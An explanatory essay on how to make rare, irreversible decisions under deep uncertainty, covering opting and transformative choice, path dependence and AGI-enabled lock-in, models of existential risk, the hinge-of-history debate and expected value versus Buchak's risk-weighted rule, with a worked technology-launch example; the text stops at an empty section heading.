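# Critical Choices under Deep Uncertainty: How to Make Rare Decisions That Shape the Long Run

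## What is a critical choice, and when is uncertainty about it deep?

A critical choice is a rare decision, with real alternatives, whose effects are very large, long-lasting and hard to reverse. People and governments make most decisions often, so they can see what happens and correct course. With a critical choice, they have little chance to practise beforehand or repair mistakes afterwards. Such a choice affects a society's trajectory, or long-run course, more than its condition at any one moment. Decision theory, the study of how to choose well when results are uncertain, is easiest to apply to ordinary choices. Philosophers, economists and policy analysts disagree about how well its tools work for rare and irreversible ones.

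Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, writes of "critical choices in individual and collective life". Other writers use different terms for much the same thing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a study of what might follow if AI began to speed up its own development, uses "grand challenges" for decisions that could significantly influence civilisation's overall trajectory. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* describes the arrival of artificial general intelligence as a "key lock-in moment". Lock-in is a condition in which values, institutions or a distribution of power become very hard to change for a very long time.

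The definition yields four tests. The decision must be rare enough that whoever makes it has few earlier cases to learn from. Its effects must be large on the scale of a whole society. Reversing it must be impossible, or so difficult that nobody is likely to do it. And the people deciding must have real alternatives, which rules out earthquakes and votes in which only one option was ever feasible. All four are matters of degree, so there will be borderline cases.

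The choice of whether to sign a proposed treaty to halt work towards superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual work, passes all four tests. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) presents it as one decision for the heads of government of the countries that develop the most advanced AI. If they refuse to sign and carry on, and the fear behind the treaty is correct, the result is human extinction. If they halt, their countries may forgo economic, military, scientific and medical benefits, and may fall behind any country that stays out or cheats. The stakes are large either way, and no government has faced the decision before. Extinction is irreversible, whereas governments can repeal a treaty, though a country that had fallen behind might struggle to catch up. The case is weakest on the test of real alternatives,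 because no head of government can bring about the halt alone.

A central bank's decision to raise interest rates by a quarter of a point is not a critical choice. The bank has real alternatives, and the decision affects millions of people. But the bank makes such decisions several times a year, has decades of records to consult, and can reverse this one at its next meeting.

### The parts of a decision

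Decision theorists break any choice down into the same few parts. The options are the things the decision-maker can do. The states of the world are the ways things might be that the decision-maker does not control. Each option, combined with each state, gives an outcome, and each outcome has a value. A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how likely a state is; across all the states the probabilities add up to 1. The expected value of an option is the sum of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

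EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

where p₁ is the probability of the first state and v₁ the value of what the option yields in it, and so on for the rest.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* uses a bet on the Super Bowl as an example. A forecaster gives the Kansas City Chiefs a 50% chance of winning, and a bookmaker offers $105 in winnings on a $100 stake. The options are to bet or not to bet, and the possible states are that the Chiefs win or lose. Betting has an expected value of 0.5 × 105 + 0.5 × (−100) = $2.50, and not betting has an expected value of zero. Someone who maximises expected value therefore bets, even though any single bet will either win $105 or lose $100.

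Maximising expected value is one decision criterion, or rule for ranking options. Some other criteria do not use probabilities, but every criterion needs a list of possible outcomes and some idea of how good or bad each would be.

Listing the options can itself cause problems. Mullen (2018) proposes that in a typical case a person's options are the decisions they are certain they can make. By that standard, a president's options include "sign the treaty" but not "halt superintelligence worldwide", which depends on what other governments do. Those governments' behaviour belongs among the states of the world. People arguing about critical choices often shift from what a government could decide to what humanity could decide, although a government and humanity have different options.

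### Opting and transformative choice

Some of the closest philosophical work on decisions like these is about choices in an individual's life. In *Opting*, an essay from the mid-1980s, Edna Ullmann-Margalit compared decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but needs replacing for very small and very large ones. Her small decisions are between perfectly balanced alternatives. For example, someone offered a bowl of identical sweets has no reason to prefer one, and simply picks. She called the large decisions opting.

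Opting has four features in her account. The choice is likely to change the person's beliefs and desires so much that they become someone different. It is irrevocable, meaning that going back is impossible or prohibitively difficult. The person knows both of these things while deciding, and believes that at least two alternatives are viable. The rejected option keeps a "shadow presence", and the person may measure their actual life against it. Her examples include a gifted young person who must choose between careers as a concert pianist and a mathematician and, tentatively, Edward VIII giving up the throne for the woman he loved. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein adds becoming a monk, changing one's nationality and getting divorced.

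A turning point is a critical choice only if the person is aware of making one. A convert feels compelled and sees no real alternative. A person who drifts makes a string of small decisions and notices only later that together they fixed the course of a career or a marriage.

Opting is a problem for the usual theory of rational choice, in which a rational person takes the option that best satisfies their desires, given their beliefs, because opting changes both. Ullmann-Margalit meant that the way a person comes to assign probabilities and preferences may change, much as a drawing flips from a vase to faces, and that nobody can tell beforehand what the new arrangement will be. A theory can model a shift in a few probabilities or preferences, but after this deeper change it is unclear whose beliefs and desires should settle whether the choice was right. *Big Decisions* (2006) describes a man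 who hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring when they did. He had a child and became boring too, but he was happy, even though his earlier self disapproved of the kind of person he became.

L. A. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, used the same decision for a different argument. Couples commonly decide whether to have children by imagining what parenthood would be like for them. Paul starts from the premise that some knowledge comes only with experience. In Frank Jackson's thought experiment, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room may know all the physics of colour and still not know what it is like to see red. Paul argues that having a first child is an experience of this kind, which makes it "epistemically transformative". The value of the outcome for the parent depends largely on what the experience is like,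 so would-be parents cannot assign the values they need to calculate expected value. For many people the experience is also "personally transformative", meaning that it replaces core preferences with very different ones. Paul concludes that choosing on the basis of imagined parenthood is not rational, whether a couple decides to have a child or to stay childless. This conclusion does not rule out deciding on other grounds.

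Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, replied that people can estimate the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. If everyone who looks into a certain box has a good experience that none of them can describe, looking is clearly sensible. Paul answered that a person who looks for this reason is no longer choosing based on what the experience will be like, and that a choice this personal should rest on values the chooser has assigned. This answer is consistent, but it concedes a lot, because anyone content to rely on other people's reports can go back to calculating expected value.

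In *Changing one's mind*, Yemima Ben-Menahem (2020) disputes another of Ullmann-Margalit's arguments, that a person's deepest values resist rational criticism because all criticism has to start from them. Ben-Menahem objects that beliefs do not form a tidy system resting on axioms. People abandon communism or life on a kibbutz when they see where it has led, and only then question its foundations. This is a convincing account of how people change their minds, but it helps less with an irrevocable step, because the disappointing results arrive too late to affect the choice.

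### From one life to a whole society

Ullmann-Margalit left out decisions that people make in an official role and that mainly affect others, such as a statesman's decision to go to war. Most critical choices are of this kind, so her account may not apply to them. Ji extends opting to groups, which may also have to set a direction before they know what it will come to mean. Other writers treat humanity as though it were one person. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) compares it to an imprudent teenager, whose choice of what to study matters mainly for the rest of their life. Sandberg (2025), in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord on seeing humanity as "a group agent, comprising all of us over all time".

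Irrevocability carries over to critical choices, and so does the puzzle about who should judge them. People who grow up under the results of a critical choice will owe some of their values to it. For example, a society that had handed most of its decisions to AI systems would judge that step using habits of mind the systems had helped to form. If anything, the puzzle is harder here, because the people who judge the choice later are different from those who made it and had no say in it.

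Paul's argument applies less well to government choices, because it depends on what an experience is like for the person who has it. A government can judge a good deal about how a choice will affect deaths, incomes and liberties without knowing what living through the results will feel like. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul accepts that people may properly choose without such knowledge when the stakes are moral.

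Societies have fewer similar cases to learn from than individuals do, which weakens the best replies to Paul. As a note in *Big Decisions* points out, marrying is rare in any one life but common across a population, so a hesitant couple can consult the experience of millions. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew builds on this by arguing that if 95% of new parents wished they were childless again, a prospective parent could expect with 95% probability to feel the same, and weigh that future preference accordingly. A country can sometimes learn from its neighbours in this way, but humanity as a whole has no counterpart to learn from.

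A society also has no single decision-maker, which the comparison of humanity to a teenager obscures. The treaty on superintelligence needs several governments to agree, and they may differ over the facts as well as over what they want. A decision can also meet all four tests for a critical choice while the people making it regard it as routine, which is Ullmann-Margalit's drifting on a larger scale.

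### Risk, Knightian uncertainty, deep uncertainty and unawareness

Risk is the easy case, in which the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Someone who draws a ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls faces a risk. Pilditch (2024) recounts in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* that psychologists have often studied human reasoning with tasks like this, using urns and packs of cards. Such tasks have a right answer, so researchers can mark people's judgements against it. Critics doubt that real-world uncertainty reduces so neatly to known outcomes and probabilities.

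Under Knightian uncertainty, which the economist Frank Knight distinguished from risk in 1921, a decision-maker can list the possible outcomes but has no sound basis for their probabilities. For example, the founder of a company whose product has no precedent knows that it may sell well, sell modestly or fail, but has no record of similar ventures from which to estimate the odds. Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, reply that the founder can always choose a probability and act on it. She can, but her partner could choose a very different one, and there may be no evidence that requires either of them to change their estimate.

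RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* defines deep uncertainty as arising when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the best model of how actions lead to consequences, or the likelihood of future events. Many analysts add disagreement about how much the various consequences matter. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes) studies century-long policy through the example of sustainable development, which involves all three problems. People dispute how economic growth affects the environment, how likely the bad scenarios are, and how much comfort today is worth giving up for people who will live in 2100. Experts usually advise governments by making predictions, but *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) argues that under these conditions prediction can often undermine trust and hinder good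 decisions. One plausible reason is that forecasting requires taking a position on the points in dispute.

Unawareness means that nobody has thought of some possible outcome or state of the world. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly gives the example that if a giraffe drank coffee, the coffee would be cold by the time it reached the stomach. Most people have never considered this, even as an unlikely possibility. Similarly, the engineers who introduced chlorofluorocarbons as safe refrigerants around 1930 had not considered the ozone layer, and chemists did not identify the danger to it until 1974. The engineers were thinking about toxicity and fire, and more data on those hazards would not have revealed this one. Some philosophers argue that, because of unawareness, nobody can rank options by their long-run effects.

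### The launch example

Suppose one decision-maker controls a new technology that is ready for use. There are three possible states of the world: the technology is safe now (S), safe only after more work (W), or never safe (U). The decision-maker can launch it at once, wait to learn which state holds and then decide, or renounce it for good. Outcomes range in value from 0 (a catastrophe) to 100 (the best available result).

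| Option | S: safe now | W: safe after more work | U: never safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, learn the state, then decide | 90 | 85 | 35 |
| Never launch | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The numbers are invented, but each row has a rationale. Launching at once brings the full benefit if the technology is safe and a catastrophe if it is not. Waiting loses 10 points if the technology was already safe, because the benefits come late. If it needs more work, the delay is a little longer and the result is 85. If it can never be made safe, the decision-maker learns this and abandons it, ending 5 points lower than if they had refused immediately. Never launching gives 40 in every case, because life goes on without the technology.

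Launching is the best option in S, waiting in W and renouncing in U, so the table alone does not determine which to choose. A decision-maker also needs either probabilities for the three states or a criterion that does not require them.

The example is a case of risk if the probabilities are agreed, and of Knightian uncertainty if they are not. Under deep uncertainty, the contents of the table would also be in doubt. One adviser might deny that waiting reveals the state, or expect a rival to launch in the meantime. Another might score a world without the technology at 70 instead of 40, which would make renouncing it a far stronger option. The table could also be missing a column, because the technology might turn out in a fourth way that nobody had imagined.

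## Can one decision settle the long-run course of events, and can it be recognised in time?

One decision can settle a society's course only if something keeps its effects in place after the people who made it are gone. Economists, political scientists and writers on AI have described several mechanisms that could do this. Some are much better supported by evidence than others, and in some cases nobody makes anything like a critical choice.

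### How the effects of a decision can last

A process is path dependent if where it ends up depends on the events along the way, including small early ones. Arthur (1983) showed in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* how this happens under increasing returns, when a product becomes more attractive as more people use it. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* gives the example of a track gauge, which is worth more to a railway if the lines it connects with use the same one.

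Suppose buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, to choose between technologies A and B. Half prefer A by 2 points and half prefer B by 2 points, but each earlier sale of a technology adds 0.1 points to its value for everyone. Once A leads by more than 20 sales, even buyers who initially preferred B do better with A, so everyone buys A from then on. With a different order of arrivals, B could have won. Arthur found that a market can settle on the worse technology even when every buyer chooses rationally, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not shift the market away from it.

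The economic historian Paul David made the QWERTY keyboard the standard example in 1985. Typists learned the layout because offices owned QWERTY machines, and offices bought the machines because typists knew the layout. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the evidence for a much better rival layout was weak. If they are right, an early accident persisted for a century but did little harm.

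No buyer in Arthur's model makes a critical choice, since each purchase is trivial. Political scientists, by contrast, study moments when a few people have unusual freedom to decide. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) discusses a pattern in which brief phases of flux, called critical junctures, interrupt long periods of institutional stability. Choices made in these phases close off alternatives and create institutions that reinforce themselves. *Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies* (Collier and Collier, 1991) had earlier used the idea to study labour movements and political regimes in Latin America. A critical juncture requires contingency, meaning that the people involved could plausibly have chosen differently. For example, Evan Lieberman argued in 2003 that Brazil and South Africa had real alternatives when they adopted their constitutions around the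 turn of the twentieth century, and that other choices would have given them very different tax systems.

A century is a long time for a political institution, but very short compared with how long humanity might last. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) write that past institutions have changed because of foreign intervention, the ageing and death of their leaders, technological and social changes that favoured new values, and internal rebellion. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, could greatly weaken all these causes of change.

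A government with AGI could store a detailed specification of its goals, with digital error correction and copies in many places to stop it degrading. It could replace officials, police and soldiers with AI systems built to pursue those goals. If experience seemed to be changing a system's goals, the government could have an unaltered copy of the original judge the system. If the government dominated the world militarily and economically, it could also watch for rivals and suppress them. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could last for millions of years. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, adds that rulers might no longer die. It gives the hypothetical example of Stalin copying his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies.

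These claims about what is feasible depend on strong assumptions. Someone would have to build AI systems that reliably pursue the goals they are given, which nobody yet knows how to do. A single power, or a coalition of most of the major powers, would also have to want such an institution. The argument is careful but speculative, and no historical case supports it. The cases that historians have documented were smaller and lasted much less time.

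### Do large-scale patterns absorb individual decisions?

Some thinkers have held that individual decisions hardly affect the course of history. Friedrich Engels wrote in 1894 that without Napoleon, someone else would have filled his place, because the conditions of the time required one. Finnveden and colleagues list modern views on which the future is already more or less determined: humanity will almost certainly die out within a million years, evolution will push intelligent life towards maximum reproduction, or moral reflection will lead everyone to the same values. If any of these is correct, present decisions mainly affect timing and detail.

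Karl Popper attacked the idea of historical laws in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that a trend, unlike a law, continues only while certain conditions hold, and people can change those conditions. He also argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects history and that nobody can predict today what people will discover only tomorrow, so nobody can scientifically predict history's future course. This is a good reply to anyone who claims to know that individual decisions make no difference in the long run. But it gives no reason to think that any particular decision will have lasting effects, and it counts equally against people who are confident about what a decision will do in 500 years.

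A decision is much more likely to last when it selects one of several outcomes that could each sustain themselves than when it holds back something many other people are trying to do. George Stephenson chose the gauge for early English railways, but other widths would have worked, and if another gauge had spread, nothing would have pushed engineers back towards his. The telephone, however, would have arrived at about the same time even if Alexander Graham Bell had given up, since he and Elisha Gray both filed papers for one on the same day in 1876.

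### How long effects last, and what they are worth

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2022) separates two doubts about influencing the far future: that people lack the power to change it, however much they know, and that they cannot tell which actions would improve it. Tarsney then considers strategies that aim to move the world into a better state that lasts. The value of such a strategy depends on how much better the state is, how far the strategy raises its probability, and how long it would last. It also depends on how long the world would otherwise have stayed in the worse state. If a government signs a treaty that its successor would have signed ten years later anyway, it has made only ten years' difference.

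In Tarsney's models, later events undo the effect of a decision at some rate. For example, a revolution might repeal a reform, or a civilisation that survived one danger might die from another. If the chance of this is 0.1% a year, the probability that the effect lasts t years is 0.999ᵗ, which falls to one half after about 690 years and is below 1% after 5,000. On average the effect lasts 1,000 years. That is far longer than any government plans for, but very short compared with the 500 million years for which Tarsney thinks civilisation could survive on Earth.

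One model assumes that humanity stays on Earth and stops growing. The other assumes that it settles space and the value of civilisation grows with the cube of time. In the simplest version of each, halving the rate doubles the expected value of a lasting difference in the first model and multiplies it by 16 in the second.

Nobody knows the true rate, and a small chance that it is very low can account for most of the expected duration. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the rate is 0.1% a year and a 1% chance that it is 0.0001% a year. The expected duration is 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,990 years, and more than nine-tenths of this comes from the 1% chance. Tarsney finds that allowing for such uncertainty strengthens the case for focusing on the far future, but also makes that case depend on small probabilities of enormous payoffs.

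Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, reaches a more surprising result about existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Thorstad's simplest model treats every such catastrophe as extinction. Each century of human life has the same value v, and each carries the same risk r of extinction. A century counts only if humanity survives it, so the expected value of the future is

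V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

With a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth 4v. With a risk of 0.1% it is worth 999v.

Now suppose that a decision removes all of this century's risk but leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. Humanity is certain to survive the first century, so one factor of (1 − r) disappears from every term:

V′ = v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v/r

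The gain is V′ − V = v/r − v(1 − r)/r = v, or exactly the value of one more century. At 20% risk the value of the future rises from 4v to 5v, and at 0.1% it rises from 999v to 1,000v. The gain is the same because higher risk means there is more danger to remove but a shorter future that humanity can expect afterwards, and these two effects cancel out. By the same reasoning, removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth f × v.

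Thorstad varies the model in several ways that make reducing risk more valuable. If the nth century from now is worth n times the present one, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.5v when r is 20%. If all centuries are instead worth the same, cutting the risk by a tenth in every one of them is worth only five-ninths of v. High risk also limits the value of other lasting changes. At 20% risk, a reform that made every future century 5% better would be worth only 0.2v, because humanity would probably not survive long enough to benefit much.

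The result changes if the danger is temporary. The time-of-perils hypothesis, named after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan's, holds that existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the next few centuries. Surviving this century then gives humanity a chance of a long, safe future. The table gives the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk, in centuries of human life, if risk is 20% per century during the perilous period.

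| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The value becomes large only if the period of peril is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad doubts that there is good reason to expect either. Sagan and Toby Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but neither explains how greater wisdom would reduce risk so much and so quickly. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. His model treats consumption as the source of danger, though people who think the risk is high mostly worry about new technology. Safety research can also create dangers, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it.

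Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, offer a more specific reason for optimism. They calculate that a constant risk of one in six per century, which is Ord's estimate for this century, gives a cumulative risk of 84% over 1,000 years. But several theories of international relations predict that states will eventually form some system of world governance, and one theorist guesses that a world state will emerge within about 200 years. Jebari and Adler argue that such a system would reduce the risk of war between great powers, slow arms races and help countries cooperate. This mechanism is plausible, but they do not estimate how far the risk would fall, and it would have to fall a very long way. A powerful world government could also cause lock-in.

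### Is the present unusually influential?

The philosopher Derek Parfit believed that the time of perils had arrived. In 1984 he wrote that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". He reasoned that humanity might soon destroy itself, but that if it survived it could spread through the galaxy.

*Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (MacAskill, 2020) argues that the idea that we live at the most influential time is probably false when stated precisely. MacAskill measures a time's influence by how much expected good a person can do by spending a given amount of resources directly rather than investing them for later. The question matters to anyone deciding whether to give money away now, because a fund earning a 5% real return would grow about 17,000-fold in 200 years. Waiting is therefore attractive unless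 the present offers unusually good opportunities.

MacAskill argues mainly from the prior, the probability that a person should assign to a claim before looking at specific evidence. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, and each person is equally likely to be among the million most influential, the probability that a given person alive today is one of them is one in a million trillion. With only a hundred trillion people, it is one in a hundred million. Raising this second figure to one in ten would take evidence that favours the claim by a factor of about 10 million, whereas a typical clinical trial with a statistically significant result supplies a factor of about 3. MacAskill also compares the claim that someone alive today is among the most influential to finding a supposedly shuffled pack of cards in perfect order. It is more likely that nobody shuffled the pack, and likewise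 that the reasoning behind the claim is wrong.

Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, replies that MacAskill's calculation takes an enormous future population for granted, whereas Parfit's claim was that humanity might not survive. If the future population is uncertain, the right prior is the average of 1/N over the possible values of N, where N is the number of people alive now or later, in millions. This can be far larger than 1 divided by the average of N. For example, a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, by itself. The prior is then at least 13 orders of magnitude above one in a million trillion.

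A different prior raises the probability further. Suppose an event such as extinction or lock-in can happen only once, and its chance per period is constant but unknown. By a rule that goes back to the mathematician Laplace, the chance of the event in the next period, after n periods without it, is 1/(n + 2). Humans have existed for roughly 2,000 centuries, which gives about 1 in 2,000 for this century. If the periods are human lives instead of centuries, the figure rises to several per cent, because people alive today make up several per cent of everyone ever born. The rule is better suited to events that can happen only once than to superlatives, where it works badly. It would have given the first human a one-half chance of being the strongest person ever.

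MacAskill's prior gives the probability that people today are the most influential ever, while Laplace's rule gives the probability that something irreversible is about to happen. The second is more relevant to critical choices, because a decision can be critical even if a later one will matter more.

MacAskill also argues from history that influence has grown with knowledge, so it will probably continue to grow. An educated European in 1600 could have done little about asteroids or supervolcanoes, and held moral views that people now deplore. Mogensen objects that earlier people shape the circumstances of later ones, so it is odd to call them less influential. The argument works only with a sharp line between direct spending and investment, which MacAskill does not clearly draw. For example, recruiting more altruists counts as investment, while changing a society's values apparently counts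 as direct spending.

Roussos, Adler and colleagues (2025), in *When and What Is the "Hinge of History"?*, examine six definitions of the hinge from other writers and propose a seventh. No definition meets all three of their criteria: putting human agency at the centre, bearing on decisions and having implications for the use of resources. They recommend studying specific risks and decisions, and point out that strong action on current risks does not depend on this being the most critical moment in history. This seems right for most purposes, although a philanthropist choosing between spending and saving still needs a way to compare the present with the future.

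MacAskill's more recent work also treats this century as very important. Forethought's 2025 essay estimates that about a third of the expected variance in the value of the future will be settled this century, mostly by things other than extinction or AI takeover. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* rates lock-in this century as at least as likely as extinction. Both estimates are personal judgements, because there is no record of similar events to calculate them from.

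### Can people recognise a critical choice in time?

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that applies to many new technologies. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but cannot foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Chlorofluorocarbons, for example, would have been easy to replace at first, but by the time chemists discovered the danger to the ozone layer, industries around the world relied on them. Governments still agreed in 1987 to phase them out, so late control is not always impossible. In the launch example, waiting is valuable because the decision-maker learns whether the technology is safe. But if only widespread use can reveal this, waiting is worth much less.

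Hindsight bias probably makes past turning points look more obvious than they were to the people involved. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas and told some of them how it had ended. Those people rated that ending as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Scholars also have trouble identifying turning points afterwards. According to *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis*, it is often hard to know exactly what researchers mean when they call an event a critical juncture.

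People also see turning points that are not there, or exaggerate real ones. MacAskill notes that current events are more salient than future ones, and that people who want action on a risk have a motive to overstate it. In the third century BC, the Chinese statesman Li Si urged the ruler of Qin to conquer his rivals, calling it "the one moment in 10,000 ages". The conquest unified China, but the dynasty fell about 15 years later.

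Warning signs are more useful if people can check them before the decision. Suppose a government is considering whether to let AI systems run its courts and police. Officials could ask what would happen if they refused, since the decision matters less if the same system would arrive anyway. They could ask what would keep the arrangement in place, and whether it would weaken any of the usual causes of change, such as elections, the retirement of leaders or pressure from other countries. They could also estimate how hard it would be to go back, and track this over time. One possible measure is the number of judges and police officers who can still do the work without AI. If that number falls every year, the choice is becoming harder to reverse, even if no single step seems important.

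These checks measure how hard a decision will be to reverse, so they cannot reveal a harm that nobody has imagined, as was once true of the damage to the ozone layer. They would also produce false alarms, since many reforms are hard to undo but do no lasting damage. Officials can limit hindsight bias and wishful thinking by writing down in advance which measurements would make them stop and reconsider, and by recording earlier warnings that proved wrong.

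## Is expected value the right guide to a choice made only once?

Someone who recognises a critical choice in time still has to rank the options. Suppose that in the launch example everyone agrees on the probabilities: a 90% chance that the technology is safe now, a 5% chance that it needs more work and a 5% chance that it can never be safe. The expected values are:

- Launch now: 0.90 × 100 + 0.05 × 0 + 0.05 × 0 = 90
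- Wait: 0.90 × 90 + 0.05 × 85 + 0.05 × 35 = 87
- Never launch: 40

Launching has the highest expected value, although it carries a 10% chance of catastrophe and waiting carries none. This result is fragile, because if the two bad states stay equally likely, launching ranks first only while the chance that the technology is safe now exceeds about 86%. Even with exact probabilities, it is unclear why someone who will choose only once should rank options by an average they will never receive.

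### The argument from the long run

The older defence of expected value is that it works well over many repetitions. The Super Bowl bet described earlier has a positive expected value, but someone who places it once has a 50% chance of losing money. After 100 independent bets of this kind, the chance of an overall loss is about 38%, and after 10,000 it is below 1%. By the law of large numbers, the average result of many independent trials is almost certain to be close to the expected value.

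A government that launches a dangerous technology has no such protection, because later launches won't make up for a catastrophe. A defender of expected value could reply that even a unique choice is one of many different choices that a person or government makes, and that luck evens out across them. This works if the stakes are similar in size. If someone makes a thousand $1 bets and one $1 million bet, the $1 million bet will determine whether they end up rich or poor.

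Repetition increases the danger when a bad result can end the series. Taking a 10% risk of catastrophe ten times leaves a 35% chance of survival (0.9¹⁰). Suppose each gamble doubles everything a society has if it succeeds and destroys the society if it fails. Each gamble multiplies the expected value by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so ten multiply it by 357, even though there is a 65% chance that the society no longer exists. After 50 gambles, the chance of survival is about 0.5%, and the expected value is still rising. Someone who maximises expected value would therefore accept every such gamble, even though repeating them makes ruin almost certain.

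### The argument from axioms

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave a different defence in the 1940s, and it applies to single choices. They considered a person choosing between lotteries, meaning options with known probabilities, whose preferences satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: anyone who prefers apples to bananas and bananas to cherries also prefers apples to cherries.
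- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of them the person prefers.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such a person chooses as if maximising the expected value of some numerical scale, called utility. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended the result to cases where the probabilities are not given, by deriving both probabilities and utilities from a person's preferences. Savage relied on the sure-thing principle, which is closely related to independence. If two options have the same results whenever some event occurs, the choice between them should depend only on what happens when it does not occur. Ahmed points out in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality* that axioms of this kind may describe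 poorly how people choose and still be good recommendations.

Continuity is the axiom people are most likely to resist for critical choices, because it implies that risking any outcome, however bad, is acceptable if the probability is small enough. Yet most people accept a tiny risk of death when they cross a road to buy a newspaper. Someone who rejects continuity for extinction has to explain why extinction is different in kind from one person's death.

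Utility in the theorem represents a person's preferences, including their caution, and need not match money, lives or any other measure of how good an outcome is. Suppose that the numbers in the launch table measure goodness, and that the decision-maker's utility is the square root of each number, so that a rise from 0 to 25 matters as much as a rise from 25 to 100. Launching then has an expected utility of 9.0 and waiting has one of 9.3, so this decision-maker can wait and still obey every axiom.

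To show that the decision-maker must launch, a defender of expected value has to assume that people should be neutral towards risks to goodness itself, which does not follow from the axioms. Savage's version of the axioms also does not determine which probabilities to use, so two advisers can both satisfy it even if their probabilities differ widely.

### Giving bad outcomes more weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks that even the axioms demand too much. In her theory, summarised in *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (Buchak, 2017), a rational person has a view about how much the worse possibilities should count compared with the better ones, as well as utilities and probabilities.

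Her rule starts from another way of calculating an expected value. Take the worst outcome, which the option guarantees, and add each possible improvement multiplied by the probability of getting at least that much. Waiting guarantees 35. It has a 95% chance of yielding at least 50 more and a 90% chance of yielding another 5 on top, so its expected value is 35 + 0.95 × 50 + 0.90 × 5 = 87, as before. Buchak replaces each of these probabilities p with r(p), where the risk function r rises from 0 to 1 and may differ from person to person. For outcomes with utilities u₁ to uₙ, from worst to best, the risk-weighted expected utility is

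REU = u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

where p₂ is the probability of getting at least u₂, and so on. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², which describes a cautious person, and the launch table gives utilities, the results are:

- Launch now: 0 + 0.90² × 100 = 81
- Wait: 35 + 0.95² × 50 + 0.90² × 5 = 84.2
- Never launch: 40

The choice flips from launching to waiting. Squaring the probabilities scores each option by the average result of the worse of two independent tries. Less caution would also flip the choice, since waiting overtakes launching once the exponent passes about 1.47. A bold person who used the square root of p would score launching at 95 and waiting at 88.

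A cautious utility scale gave the same verdict without any new theory, so Buchak needs cases that no utility scale can handle. Her main one is a puzzle that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Briggs (2015), in *Risk and Rationality*, a review of Buchak's book, sets it out with three prizes:

| Lottery | 89% chance | 10% chance | 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | OK | OK | OK |
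| B | OK | Good | Bad |
| C | Bad | OK | OK |
| D | Bad | Good | Bad |

Many people prefer A to B because A is certain. They also prefer D to C because both are long shots and D has the better prize. Expected utility can't produce both preferences, whatever utilities the outcomes have, because preferring A requires 0.11 times the utility of OK to exceed 0.10 times that of Good plus 0.01 times that of Bad, and preferring D requires the reverse. Buchak's rule allows both. With utilities of 0 for Bad, 1 for OK and 2 for Good, and with squared probabilities, A scores 1 and B 0.99, while D scores 0.02 and C 0.012.

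Buchak also proved that her rule follows from axioms weaker than those for expected utility. An appeal to axioms therefore cannot settle the matter without an argument that reason requires the stronger ones.

### Objections to the risk-weighted rule

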